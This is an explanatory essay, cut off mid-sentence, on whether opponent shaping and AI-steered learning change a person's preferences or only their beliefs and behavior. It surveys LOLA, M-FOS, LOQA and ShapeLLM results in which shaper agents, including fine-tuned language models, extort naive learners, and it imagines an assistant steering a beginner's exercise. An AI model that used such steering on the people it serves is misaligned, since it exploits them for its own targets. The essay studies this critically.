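# Does shaping how a person learns change their preferences, or only their beliefs and behavior?

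## What can change when a person learns

Opponent shaping is a family of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. A program that shapes another chooses its actions partly for their effect on what the other will learn. The other program's behavior changes, but its payoffs (the numbers representing how good each outcome is for it) stay as the modeler set them. People also learn from experience, and parents, employers and software influence which experiences people get. Economists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether steering a person this way changes what the person wants, or only what the person believes and does. Their disagreement bears on whether such steering is preference manipulation, which roughly means changing what a person wants by illegitimate means.

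Suppose someone who has barely swum or run before starts exercising, and an AI assistant decides when they try each activity. After a month of following its decisions, the beginner says they prefer running. Real projects come close to this. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a planned trial that will follow 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients for about 36 weeks each, with a reinforcement-learning system personalizing activity suggestions for roughly half of them.

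Several things could have changed during the month. The beginner may have got into the habit of running, or found out that the pool is crowded after work. Perhaps the swims mostly fell on cold evenings and the runs on fine mornings, and the weather affected how pleasant each activity seems to the beginner. Or the beginner may now like being out of breath on an empty road for its own sake, when a month ago they did not. It is also possible that they would have liked it all along and needed a month to find out. The beginner could naturally say "I prefer running" in every one of these cases, so telling them apart requires some vocabulary.

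### Policies, beliefs, values and preferences

A policy is an agent's current mapping from situations to actions. The notation π(a | s) means the probability that the agent takes action a in situation s, so π(run | free morning) is the probability that the beginner runs when a morning is free. In a program, numbers called the policy parameters, θ, determine the policy. Someone who starts running because their shoes are by the door has a new policy but may have the same opinion of running as before.

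Here, a belief is a probability P(o | a) that action a leads to outcome o, and the reward function R(o) assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2025) gives the example of a person who believes that opening the fridge leads to a chocolate bar with probability 0.9. The person's reward function gives the chocolate a 10 and the fridge a 0, because the chocolate is valuable in itself and the fridge is only a means to it.

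A learned value, V(a), is a third kind of quantity: the agent's running estimate, built from experience, of how rewarding an option will be. Psychologists often model it with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which *Human orbitofrontal cortex signals decision outcomes to sensory cortex during behavioral adaptations* states in essentially this form:

V ← V + α(r − V)

r is the reward the person has just received, and r − V is the surprise, the gap between that reward and the estimate. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise goes into the new estimate. The estimate depends almost entirely on the last outing when α is near 1, and barely changes over a whole month when α is near 0. Learned values can be very inaccurate estimates of the rewards they track. For example, a beginner who has only swum in cold water will have a low V(swim), even if they would love swimming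 in a warm pool.

Preferences compare two things. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences*, A ≻ B means that the agent considers A better than B. *Preferences* warns that the things compared are often underdescribed. In its example, nobody prefers coffee to tea as such, since a customer may prefer drinking coffee while a merchant prefers stocking it. "I prefer running" is also underdescribed, because it leaves out what the running is for.

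A fundamental preference closes the gap. It is a preference x ≻ y over fully described outcomes, and it does not rest on beliefs about what those outcomes lead to. A derived preference is a preference over options that follows from fundamental preferences together with beliefs. In the usual formal treatment, the agent weights the worth of each outcome by its probability and adds up:

run ≻ swim exactly when Σ P(o | run) R(o) > Σ P(o | swim) R(o)

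Suppose the beginner wants to lose weight and thinks running works faster than swimming. Their preference for running is then derived from that goal and that belief, so one good article on swimming could reverse it without changing what they fundamentally want.

A preference is derived if other preferences and beliefs give the person reason to hold it, regardless of what event caused it. New information can therefore also change a preference that is not derived. Suppose the beginner hears about a drowning at the pool and from then on cannot bear the water, although they know that the pool is as safe as before and would dislike it even with a guarantee of safety. Information caused the new dislike, but the dislike does not follow from the new fact and what the beginner already wanted.

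### Three places to intervene

A learning rule is the procedure by which experience changes an agent's policy, beliefs or learned values. People loosely use "shaping" someone's learning rule to mean any of three interventions, which may have quite different effects on what the person wants. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, someone can choose the experiences that produce the reward r, alter settings such as the learning rate α, or change what the learner registers as r.

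The assistant in the example chooses which experiences the beginner has. It might schedule runs on fine mornings. It might also stop scheduling swims after one miserable evening, in which case V(swim) stays low because there are no later swims to correct it. These choices change the beginner's experiences but not how the beginner learns from them.

Besides the learning rate, the settings include the prior, meaning the estimates or beliefs the learner starts from, and the willingness to explore, meaning how often the learner tries an option that does not currently look best. Strictly, exploration belongs to a separate component. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, for instance, builds each of its 21 models of choice from a learning rule, which updates values, and a choice rule, which turns values into probabilities of choosing. But it makes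 sense to count exploration as a setting here, because a learner who never explores never gets the experiences that would correct a bad estimate.

Drugs can directly change the settings of a person's learning. In *Effect of lysergic acid diethylamide (LSD) on reinforcement learning in humans*, healthy volunteers learned by trial and error which of three stimuli usually paid off, then had to relearn when the payoffs switched. They did this once on LSD and once on placebo. In the fitted models, LSD's most pronounced effect was a higher learning rate for rewards. In *Comparable roles for serotonin in rats and humans*, 32 people took a single dose of the antidepressant escitalopram and 33 took a placebo. The drug lowered the reward learning rate by about 0.2 on average. These rates are estimated by fitting a model to people's choices, not observed directly, but they give some reason to think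 an outsider could change the settings of human learning.

Experience may also change the settings of a person's learning rule, which blurs the line between giving the rule new input and adjusting it. Participants in *Learning environment-specific learning rates* played slot machines in two imaginary casinos, one stable and one volatile, and used a higher learning rate in the volatile one even when the task switched between casinos at random from trial to trial. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* also found higher learning rates under high volatility, mainly when the outcomes were not very noisy. But in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, adolescents and adults had lower learning rates in the volatile environment, contrary to the researchers' prediction, though they did adapt how randomly they chose. So people seem to adjust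 some setting when the world becomes less predictable, and which one they adjust probably depends on the task. An assistant with an erratic schedule could therefore unintentionally change how the beginner learns.

Finally, one can change the signal that the learner treats as reward. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built programs that do this to one another. In the smallest version of their Escape Room game, one player gains 10 points by leaving through a door, but the door opens only if the other player pulls a lever, which loses that player 1 point. The first player can send the second 2 points for pulling it. The second player then learns from the game's reward plus the gift, and Yang and colleagues describe this as altering the recipient's objective.

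This description is less obviously right for a person. If the assistant paid the beginner for each run, the beginner might run more because they already like money. Running would have a new consequence, but the beginner's ranking of fully described outcomes could stay the same. The change would be deeper if the beginner started caring about the token itself. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes two travelers who skipped the opera and canceled dinners with a friend because they had not met their Fitbit step goals. Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases in which a simplified, external version of a person's values comes to dominate their practical reasoning. The term does not cover using step counts as a rough guide to health and dropping them when they stop serving that purpose. A beginner captured by step counts might prefer running to swimming merely because swimming adds no steps.

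Like money and step counts, reaching a goal can serve as a reward. The paper *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* reviews evidence that people give value to a new outcome because it serves a current objective, and then learn from that outcome much as they learn from established rewards. An assistant that sets the beginner a target number of runs may therefore be supplying a new reward signal, even if it hands out nothing.

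Standard opponent shaping influences a learner only through its experiences. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) define each agent's reward function as part of the game, so no player can change it, and the shaping agent affects the other's next update only through its own policy. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, describe the same kind of influence between language models as working "through interaction alone". Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, write the learner's internal state as η and its learning rule as a function U that computes a new state from the old state and the latest observations. η can be policy parameters, as in the older method, or beliefs, as in theirs. In both versions, the shaper changes η through what the learner observes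 and leaves U fixed.

### Nobody wrote down a person's payoffs

In such a model, shaping does not change the learner's preferences. Anyone can confirm this by reading the reward function, which the modeler wrote and which is the same after training as before. The same check isn't possible for the beginner, who has no written reward function.

The environment doesn't supply an external standard of value either. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* makes this point about food and drink, where such a standard would seem most plausible. It argues that the world provides the calories, but mechanisms inside the animal, presumably products of evolution, generate the evaluation. Rigoli asks where those evaluations come from and whether learning can add to the ones that evolution produced. If it can, then a person's R is partly a product of the learning process that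 the assistant is steering.

Before the month began, there may also have been no fact about which activity the beginner preferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incomplete preferences that a person can complete in exactly one way, typically because they already have a full ranking to discover, from those they could complete in several ways, where the result is undetermined. If the beginner's preferences were of the second kind, another schedule could have produced a contented swimmer, and neither result would have been a mistake about what the beginner really liked.

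Whether learning changed a person's preferences can depend on what we take wanting to be, even when we know all the facts about the person's reward system. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) considers Marge, who expects to hate frog legs, tries them to avoid upsetting a host, loves them, and orders them from then on. On an earlier theory, due to Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, a person desires something if their reward system treats it as a reward when they get it. Marge then wanted frog legs all along, or at least wanted something with that taste and did not know that frog legs had it. On Pober's theory, a person desires what their reward system expects to be rewarding, so Marge formed a new desire when she tried them. The two theories would also give different answers about a beginner who expects to hate running and comes to love it.

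The main answers to what changed differ in what they hold fixed. One applies the account of the algorithms directly to people, so that the beginner's policy has changed but the standard it serves has not. A second goes back to *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), which holds that fundamental preferences are stable and that apparent changes of taste have other explanations, such as new information. Rigoli's account supports a third answer, that experience can turn a once neutral outcome into something wanted for its own sake, so a month of running could change what the beginner fundamentally wants. A fourth treats the month as preference discovery, in which the beginner finds out by experience what they like and the assistant controls which discoveries they get to make. Finally, *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) holds that people construct their preferences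 and keep revising them through experience, including their experience with AI.

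## The view that only behavior changes

The strongest argument that shaping changes a beginner's policy but not what they want is mathematical. In a model of opponent shaping, one can write down everything that changes and everything that stays fixed.

### One step of shaping

LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues named after the title of their paper, involves two agents whose policies depend on parameters θ₁ and θ₂. V₁(θ₁, θ₂) is the total reward agent 1 can expect when both agents follow those policies, with later rewards counting for less, and V₂(θ₁, θ₂) is the same quantity for agent 2. V₂ is the reward agent 2 would actually get on average, whereas V(a) in the Rescorla–Wagner rule is a learned estimate.

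Agent 2 is a naive learner, meaning that it improves its own payoff while treating agent 1 as a fixed part of the environment. At each update it changes its parameters by

Δθ₂ = η ∇θ₂ V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

The gradient ∇θ₂ V₂ is the direction in which a small change in θ₂ would raise V₂ fastest, and η sets how far agent 2 steps that way. (Here η is a single number, not the internal state for which Sane and colleagues use the same letter.)

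A naive agent 1 would improve V₁(θ₁, θ₂) in the same manner. A LOLA agent instead maximizes

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

which is its expected reward after agent 2 has taken its next step. θ₁ now matters in two ways. It affects agent 1's reward directly, and it also affects where agent 2 will step, since the gradient of V₂ depends on what agent 1 is doing. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which refines the method, stresses this point: LOLA treats Δθ₂ as a function of θ₁.

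To turn the objective into an update, Foerster and colleagues assume that the learner's step is small and approximate:

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇θ₂ V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

They then substitute the formula for Δθ₂ and differentiate with respect to θ₁, ignoring any effect of θ₁ on the last factor. The shaper should therefore move in the direction

∇θ₁ V₁ + η (∇θ₂ V₁)ᵀ ∇θ₁∇θ₂ V₂

The first term is ordinary self-improvement. The second is the product of how much agent 1 gains when θ₂ changes and how much θ₁ can affect the direction of that change. V₂ appears in the second term only as something the shaper takes into account, and the update does not alter it.

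A small invented case makes this concrete. Suppose the assistant also picks the beginner's running routes. Let θ₁ be the trouble it takes over them and θ₂ how much the beginner runs, with both starting at 0, and let

V₁ = θ₂ − θ₁²/2

V₂ = θ₁θ₂ − θ₂²/2

The assistant's payoff rises as the beginner runs more and falls as the assistant puts in more effort. The beginner enjoys running more when the routes are better, but dislikes the tiredness it causes. Let η be 0.5.

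If the assistant is naive, neither it nor the beginner moves, because both of their slopes are 0 at the start. The slope of V₁ with respect to θ₁ is −θ₁, and the beginner's slope is θ₁ − θ₂.

A shaping assistant predicts the beginner's next step before choosing its own. Starting from 0, the beginner will move to 0.5 × (θ₁ − 0), or 0.5θ₁. Substituting this for θ₂ makes the assistant's payoff 0.5θ₁ − θ₁²/2, which is greatest at θ₁ = 0.5. So the assistant picks 0.5, the beginner moves to 0.25, and the assistant's payoff rises from 0 to 0.125.

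The beginner now runs, and their payoff has risen from 0 to about 0.094. Because the routes are better, the amount of running that would suit them best has also risen, from 0 to 0.5. But their payoff function, V₂, is still θ₁θ₂ − θ₂²/2. They would have enjoyed a good route on the first day too, and disliked being tired just as much. If the assistant stopped making an effort, the beginner's running would halve with every update and fade back toward 0.

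The beginner could accurately say, "I like running more than I used to." On the view that only behavior changes, this means that running has become more rewarding by a standard the beginner had all along.

### Shaping a whole course of learning

LOLA looks only one update ahead, so it can leave out later effects. In the running example, if the assistant held θ₁ steady through many updates, θ₂ would rise to θ₁. The assistant's eventual payoff would then be θ₁ − θ₁²/2, which is highest at θ₁ = 1, so it should take twice as much trouble as LOLA recommends.

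*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the learner's whole course of training as a game, called a meta-game. In each move of the meta-game, the shaper chooses a policy for an entire episode of the ordinary game. The learner updates after the episode, and the shaper uses the result to choose its next policy. In the simpler games this repeats for 100 updates, and the shaper's score is its total reward. The shaper learns by trial and error which sequences of policies score well. The method, M-FOS, is "model-free" because it needs no formula for how the learner learns, although in the simpler games it does see the learner's current policy.

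Its main test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In Lu and colleagues' version, each gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. In any single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two naive learners end up averaging −1.98, close to the −2 they would get by always defecting. Foerster and colleagues had found that two LOLA agents do better because they learn tit-for-tat, in which each mostly copies the other's last move.

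Against a naive learner, the M-FOS shaper averages −0.51 and the learner averages −2.14. The shaper plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates readily, then alternates between outright defection and a policy that still rewards cooperation somewhat but keeps most of the gain for the shaper. Lu and colleagues point out that the learner's updates do not reach the best response in one step, so its policy keeps lagging behind. The learner's payoffs stay the same throughout, and each update improves its policy against what the shaper has just done, but the learner still ends up with less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting.

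Slow learning makes this worse but isn't essential. Lu and colleagues also built a learner that is given the shaper's next policy in advance and plays the best response to it. The shaper still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to what game theorists call extortion. Under extortion, the learner gains by cooperating, but the extortioner gains more.

These exploited learners are all naive or nearly so. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA assumes its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong whenever the opponent is any other kind, including another LOLA agent. This error can hurt both agents. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head for each other, and a crash gives each a payoff of −100. Lu and colleagues found that a pair of LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve. A beginner who notices that the assistant is trying to steer them is no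 longer a naive learner either, so results on naive learners probably overstate how easily the assistant could steer such a person.

### Steering the learner's estimates

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, work through the learner's action values. An action value Q₂(s, b) is the total reward agent 2 expects if it takes action b in situation s. LOQA assumes that agent 2 favors actions with high values according to the rule

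π₂(b | s) = exp(Q₂(s, b)) / Σ exp(Q₂(s, b′))

where the sum runs over all the actions available. If cooperating and defecting have equal values, the learner picks each half the time. If cooperating is worth 1 more, it cooperates about 73% of the time.

The shaper can change these values because they depend on how it responds. In Aghajohari and colleagues' illustration, both players start out choosing at random. If the shaper then defects more often after the learner defects, defecting brings the learner lower returns, so the value of defecting falls and the learner defects less. The learner's reward function r₂, which sets what each combination of moves is worth to it, does not change. An action value is learned and tied to a situation, and one could reasonably call it a belief, in which case LOQA changes more than behavior.

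A later method, Advantage Alignment, gets a similar effect more cheaply. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), its inventors proved that controlling others through their action values is equivalent to ordinary policy learning with one extra term. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used it to fine-tune language models. An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. Agent 1 normally reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment replaces that with

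A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k), summed over earlier times k

Here β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ, a number below 1, makes recent events count for more. The sum measures how well things have lately gone for agent 1. Agent 1 learns a kind of reciprocity, favoring actions that are good for agent 2 when the sum is positive and actions that are bad for agent 2 when it is negative. Training requires the other agent's advantages, which come from its payoffs, but uses them only as measurements.

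### Newer shapers need to know less

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, let a program discover its own rule for updating its policy. Once in use, the rule uses only the shaper's payoffs and the moves it has seen, without access to the learner's parameters, policy, learning rule or rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players begin by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperates in 92.9% of rounds and the shaper in 16.4%. By then, the shaper's reward per round has doubled and the learner's has halved.

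Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with the shaper using its final policy from the start. The learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so it had been steered by the way the shaper's policy changed over time. If something similar is true of people, nobody could tell whether an assistant had steered the beginner by inspecting a single week's schedule. The method did not produce shaping in the Coin Game, where players move around a grid collecting coins. The rule it discovered there was almost the same as ordinary learning.

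Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that a shaper can exploit an agent whose parameters never change. They trained an agent against many different opponents until it could work out whom it was facing from the moves so far and adapt within a single game. Then they froze its parameters and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, pushing it into cooperation on unfair terms.

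This may be the purest case for the view. The frozen agent's payoffs and its mapping from histories of play to actions stay the same. The second agent only supplies a different history. People presumably adapt this way too. When someone adjusts to a new tennis partner over an afternoon, few would say the partner has changed what that person wants.

### Judging harm by the learner's own payoffs

If shaping doesn't change the learner's payoffs, they can be used to measure what shaping did to the learner. Experiments that Garcia Segura and colleagues published in October 2025 show how well this works. Their method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and related methods to language models. Both players are copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and both learn through PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

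Each training trial had five episodes, and each episode had 20 rounds of a two-player game. The learner received the rules and the last pair of moves, and updated after every episode. The shaper also received a running count of how often each outcome had occurred in the trial. It updated only when the trial ended, so it learned from how its play affected several of the learner's updates. For comparison, the researchers trained pairs in which both models were naive learners. They repeated each shaping experiment with five random seeds and had every trained pair play 100 more games.

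In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. If only one player defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The stag hunt gives each player 4 if both hunt stag and 1 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. The table gives average rewards per round.

| Game | Each player, no shaper | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
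|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus for the shaper if both cooperate | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Shaping clearly hurt the learner in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The learner's payoff fell from 1.00 to 0.10, though it could have earned at least 1 in every round by defecting. The shaper sharply cut its own cooperation early in training, held it for a while at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and then slowly withdrew most of the rest. Shaping helped just as clearly in the stag hunt, where all the pairs learned to hunt stag, compared with only 10% without shaping.

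The learner has the same payoffs in both versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The only difference is that mutual cooperation is worth 6 to the shaper in the second version instead of 3, and this raised the learner's reward from 0.10 to 2.86. So whether shaping harmed this learner depended on what the shaper stood to gain, and the learner's own wants didn't have to change in either case.

The shaper's extra information does not explain the results in the prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of past outcomes within the episode, both players still ended at 1.00. But the experiments cover only one small model choosing between two fixed moves in very simple games, so the size of the effects may not carry over to richer settings.

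Someone who thinks that only behavior changes can therefore still object to shaping. If the assistant had the beginner running on a bad knee to meet its own targets, the beginner could complain by the standards they held before the month began. On this view, the complaint would be about exploitation, not a change in what they want. It is less clear which standard to apply when a shaper hands out rewards. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room, the player who pulls the lever comes out ahead only if the reward they are given for it is counted.

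### Fixed payoffs are an assumption

These models are problematic as evidence about people because the modeler fixed V₂ in advance. No experiment with these algorithms could therefore have shown a learner's payoffs changing.

The mathematics of shaping does not depend on the assumption either. Sane and colleagues prove that, for any internal state the learner updates smoothly, the effect of the shaper's parameters on the shaper's own payoff splits into a direct part and a part that runs through that state. The theorem would still apply if that state included the learner's tastes.

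The running example needs only one more term to show this. Let the beginner's payoff be

V₂ = (θ₁ + w)θ₂ − θ₂²/2

where w is how much they enjoy running regardless of the route. At first w is 0, and the beginner's first step is to 0.25, exactly as before. Now suppose that a month of running raises w to 0.1. When the assistant stops taking trouble over the routes, the beginner no longer drifts back to 0, because some running is now worth it for its own sake. In this version the same shaping has changed the payoffs themselves. The choice between the two versions is a question about human beings, and only evidence from people, such as experiments on how they learn, can answer it.

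The payoff table in ShapeLLM is a score that the researchers used to train gemma-2-2b-it. It covers almost everything the training rewarded, but the training also penalized the model for drifting too far from its original behavior. Even for a language model, saying that the table represents what the model wants requires a further assumption.

A defender of the view can accept all this and make a more modest claim. The models prove that behavior can change in large and damaging ways with no change in payoffs. The change can also last. Once both players in the stag hunt are hunting stag, each gets 4 for continuing and 3 for switching alone, so a learner could keep hunting stag long after the shaper had been replaced by an ordinary partner who also hunted stag. Anyone who says that the assistant changed what the beginner wants therefore needs more evidence than the beginner's new habits, even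 if those habits are stubborn. This reply is sound, but it shows only that behavior might be all that changed.

### If a preference is a pattern of choice

The other objection concerns the word "preference". Many economists hold some form of revealed preference theory, which says that preferences are patterns in what people choose. In a strict version, a person prefers A to B if and only if they never choose B when A is also available. Suppose the beginner used to swim on some days when they could have run, and now always runs. By this definition, the change in what they choose is itself a new preference for running, so it makes no sense to say that only their behavior changed.

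The strict version has an awkward consequence in ShapeLLM's prisoner's dilemma, where the learner ends up cooperating with a shaper that almost always defects. When the shaper defects, the learner gets 0 for cooperating but would have earned 1 by defecting too. If its choices define its preferences, then it prefers 0 to 1, and by its current preferences the shaping did it no harm. Given the payoffs, it is much more natural to say that the shaper trained the learner to make a mistake.

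*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) presents a more careful version of the theory in response to the criticism that one cannot read preferences from choices without appealing to the person's beliefs. Thoma concedes that describing a person's options requires a limited appeal to mental states, but argues that preference itself can remain a matter of behavior. This concession would soften the objection considerably. If the beginner's options are "run on a dull road" and "run on a pleasant path", someone who always turned down the first and would always have accepted the second shows one constant pattern of choice, and the assistant changed which option was on offer. So a behavioral account need not count every new policy as a new preference, though it must do so when the person chooses differently between options that are the same in every relevant respect.

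Mentalists reject the definition. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe behaviorism as the view that preferences and beliefs are only constructs for redescribing what people do. They defend mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real but not directly observable, like electrons. They argue that mentalism fits the best scientific practice.

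Much of the mentalist case is that preferences explain choices. Saying that the beginner runs because they prefer running seems to explain why they run, but it wouldn't if "prefers running" just meant "chooses running". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on a view of explanation that revealed preference theorists should reject. The unificationist alternative is, roughly, that we explain things by showing how many of them fit a few general patterns. A preference ordering that fits hundreds of the beginner's choices could then explain each of them without being a cause inside the beginner's head.

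That may be enough for an economist who wants to predict how many people will take up running. It helps less in working out what the assistant did to one particular beginner, because that requires distinguishing a person who has come to want something else from one who has learned to choose badly by their own standards. The mentalist can draw this distinction, which a strict behaviorist has trouble even stating.

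Mentalism does not establish that only behavior changes, however. Under mentalism, that view is a claim about the beginner's mind, and taken literally, the claim is probably false. In LOQA's model, the learner's estimates of how good its options are change along with its choices. If people learn in anything like this way, something in the beginner's mind changed during the month, whether or not it was what they fundamentally want.

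## The view that beliefs change and fundamental preferences do not

If something in the beginner's mind changed during the month, the simplest explanation is that their beliefs did. They may now prefer running because they expect something different from it, while wanting the same things from exercise as before. This is the standard position in rational choice theory, which is used throughout economics and much of political science. Dietrich and List (2011) describe the position in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* before arguing against it. On this view, a rational agent has fixed preferences over fully described outcomes, and their preferences among options change only when they get new information about where those options lead, so experience changes P(o | a) but not R(o).

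### A reversal with no change of taste

Suppose a student is deciding whether to apply to a university. Applying takes effort, and the student doesn't know whether the university would accept them. Decision theorists call the number that measures how good an outcome is for someone its utility, which does the same job as R(o). The student's utilities are:

| | University would accept | University would not accept |
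|---|---|---|
| Apply | 20 | −10 |
| Don't apply | 0 | 0 |

If p is the student's probability that the university would accept them, the expected utility of applying is

20p − 10(1 − p) = 30p − 10

When p is 0.4, applying is worth 2 and not applying is worth 0, so the student prefers to apply. When p is 0.2, applying is worth −4, so the student prefers not to. The preference reverses as p crosses one third, but the numbers in the table stay the same, so a student who decides not to apply still wants a place just as much.

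Bayes' rule, which tells a person how far evidence should move a probability, can take the student from 0.4 to 0.2 in one step. Say a former admissions officer reads the student's draft and is discouraging. The student thinks this verdict had a 0.3 chance if the university would accept them and a 0.8 chance if it wouldn't. Then

P(accept | discouraging) = (0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.12 / 0.60 = 0.2

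An encouraging verdict would have raised the probability to 0.7. One conversation was therefore enough to reverse the preference, and it would have done so even if the officer had private reasons for discouraging the student.

### Stigler and Becker on acquired tastes

Nobody would say that the student's tastes changed. Stigler and Becker argued that unchanging tastes can explain even the cases where people do say so, including addiction, habit, advertising and fashion. They also held that tastes differ little between people, a stronger claim that isn't needed to explain the student's case.

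Their method starts from the point that people want goods for the results they bring, as with the customer who wants coffee to drink and the merchant who wants it to stock. Stigler and Becker accordingly suppose that people value "commodities" which they produce for themselves out of purchased goods, time and skill. One of these is music appreciation, M, which depends on the time t someone spends listening and on their music capital S, a stock of skill and experience:

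M = M(t, S)

Past listening builds up the listener's music capital, S, and a larger S makes each further hour of listening yield more appreciation, M. The listener's utility function, U(M, Z), where Z stands for all other commodities, never changes. An experienced listener consumes more appreciation because each unit takes less listening time to produce. Stigler and Becker call the cost of producing a unit its shadow price, because appreciation has no market price.

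The same reasoning applies to running. Suppose the beginner wants exhilaration. An hour of running gives 1 unit of it in the first week and 2 units a month later, once they have found their pace and stopped getting a stitch. An hour of swimming gives 1.5 units throughout. Someone who wants only the most exhilaration per hour will swim in the first week and run in the fifth.

Heroin works the other way in their model. Each use reduces a stock of "euphoric capital", so the user needs more heroin to get the same euphoria next time. If the user's demand for euphoria falls only a little as the heroin needed to produce it rises, they will take increasing amounts of heroin while getting less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who accurately foresaw this is better off than if someone had stopped them. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of fixed tastes. If heroin changes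 what people want, they may judge the outcome by different standards before and during the addiction.

Experience can also improve skill, however, which is not a belief. A runner who has found their pace gets more out of an hour of running than before, even if they haven't noticed. The standard position is therefore more plausible if it says that experience changes both beliefs and abilities. In an example from Chapman and Gneezy (2024), parents offer a child computer time for reading the first three chapters of a book, hoping that the child will then want to read on without a reward. The child might gain both a belief and an ability, by learning that the book is good and by getting to know the characters, which makes the fourth chapter more enjoyable than it would have been on its own.

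Advertising is the case closest to shaping, because someone else supplies the experience for their own purposes. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that the central function of advertising is to create desires. Stigler and Becker reply that it gives consumers knowledge, "whether real or fancied", about what a product will do for them. In their account, this knowledge can lower the apparent price of something the consumer already wants. Suppose a $100 jacket seems to offer 2 units of social distinction, at $50 each. After a successful campaign it seems to offer 4 units, at $25 each, and the consumer buys it. They want distinction no more than before, even if the campaign was entirely false. Someone who holds this view can still think that steering a consumer is seriously wrong, but they would call the wrong deception or exploitation and deny that the consumer's tastes have changed.

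### Three models of preference change

The philosopher Richard Bradley examined Becker's thesis that tastes are fixed in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009). The three models differ in what they allow to vary when a preference changes.

| Model | Information | Prior beliefs | Fundamental desires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Can change | Fixed | Fixed |
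| Jeffrey conditioning | Can change | Can change | Fixed |
| Generalized conditioning | Can change | Can change | Can change |

Classical conditioning here means updating by Bayes' rule, not Pavlovian conditioning. In the reaction to the officer, for example, the student learned one fact, and the new probability of 0.2 followed from probabilities they already held.

Jeffrey conditioning takes its name from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and covers evidence that leaves a person unsure what they have learned. *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* gives things partly perceived or remembered as the most familiar occasion for it. If the student only overhears the officer through a door, they might become 0.9 sure that the verdict was discouraging. Their probability of acceptance is then an average of the two possible results, weighted by how likely each now seems:

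0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25

Applying is now worth −2.5, so the student still prefers not to apply. The same paper argues that a person's conditional beliefs, or what they think one thing shows about another, can change in ways that no new fact explains. The student might decide on reflection that this officer would discourage almost anybody. If the student then puts their chance at 0.4 even given the verdict, applying is worth 2 again.

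Generalized conditioning allows the kind of change that the standard position rules out. Suppose a place at the university comes to matter less to the student, so that applying and getting in is worth 5 instead of 20. With the chance of admission still at 0.4, applying is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 10, or −4, the same as after the discouraging verdict. The student would not apply in either case, whether from a loss of interest or a loss of confidence. *Supposition and Choice*, following Jeffrey, calls the loss of confidence a doxastic change in expected value and the loss of interest a valuational one.

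Bradley thinks a theory of preference change should allow for changes in both beliefs and fundamental preferences. *The kinematics of belief and desire* treats preference change as making up one's mind, which involves more than mechanically adding information to intrinsic desires. But a formal model in which desires can change doesn't show that they do, and it may not describe the process well. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, calls Bradley's Bayesian model unrealistic and argues that it neglects an important mechanism of change.

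### What shaping does to beliefs

An assistant that only decides when the beginner runs and swims affects their information. Suppose the beginner keeps a tally of pleasant and unpleasant outings. For each activity they start as if they had already had one of each, so both have a 0.5 chance of being pleasant. (Bayes' rule gives the same estimates to someone who begins by thinking every success rate equally likely.) The assistant then schedules eight runs on fine mornings, seven of them pleasant, and two swims on cold evenings, both miserable. The beginner's estimates become

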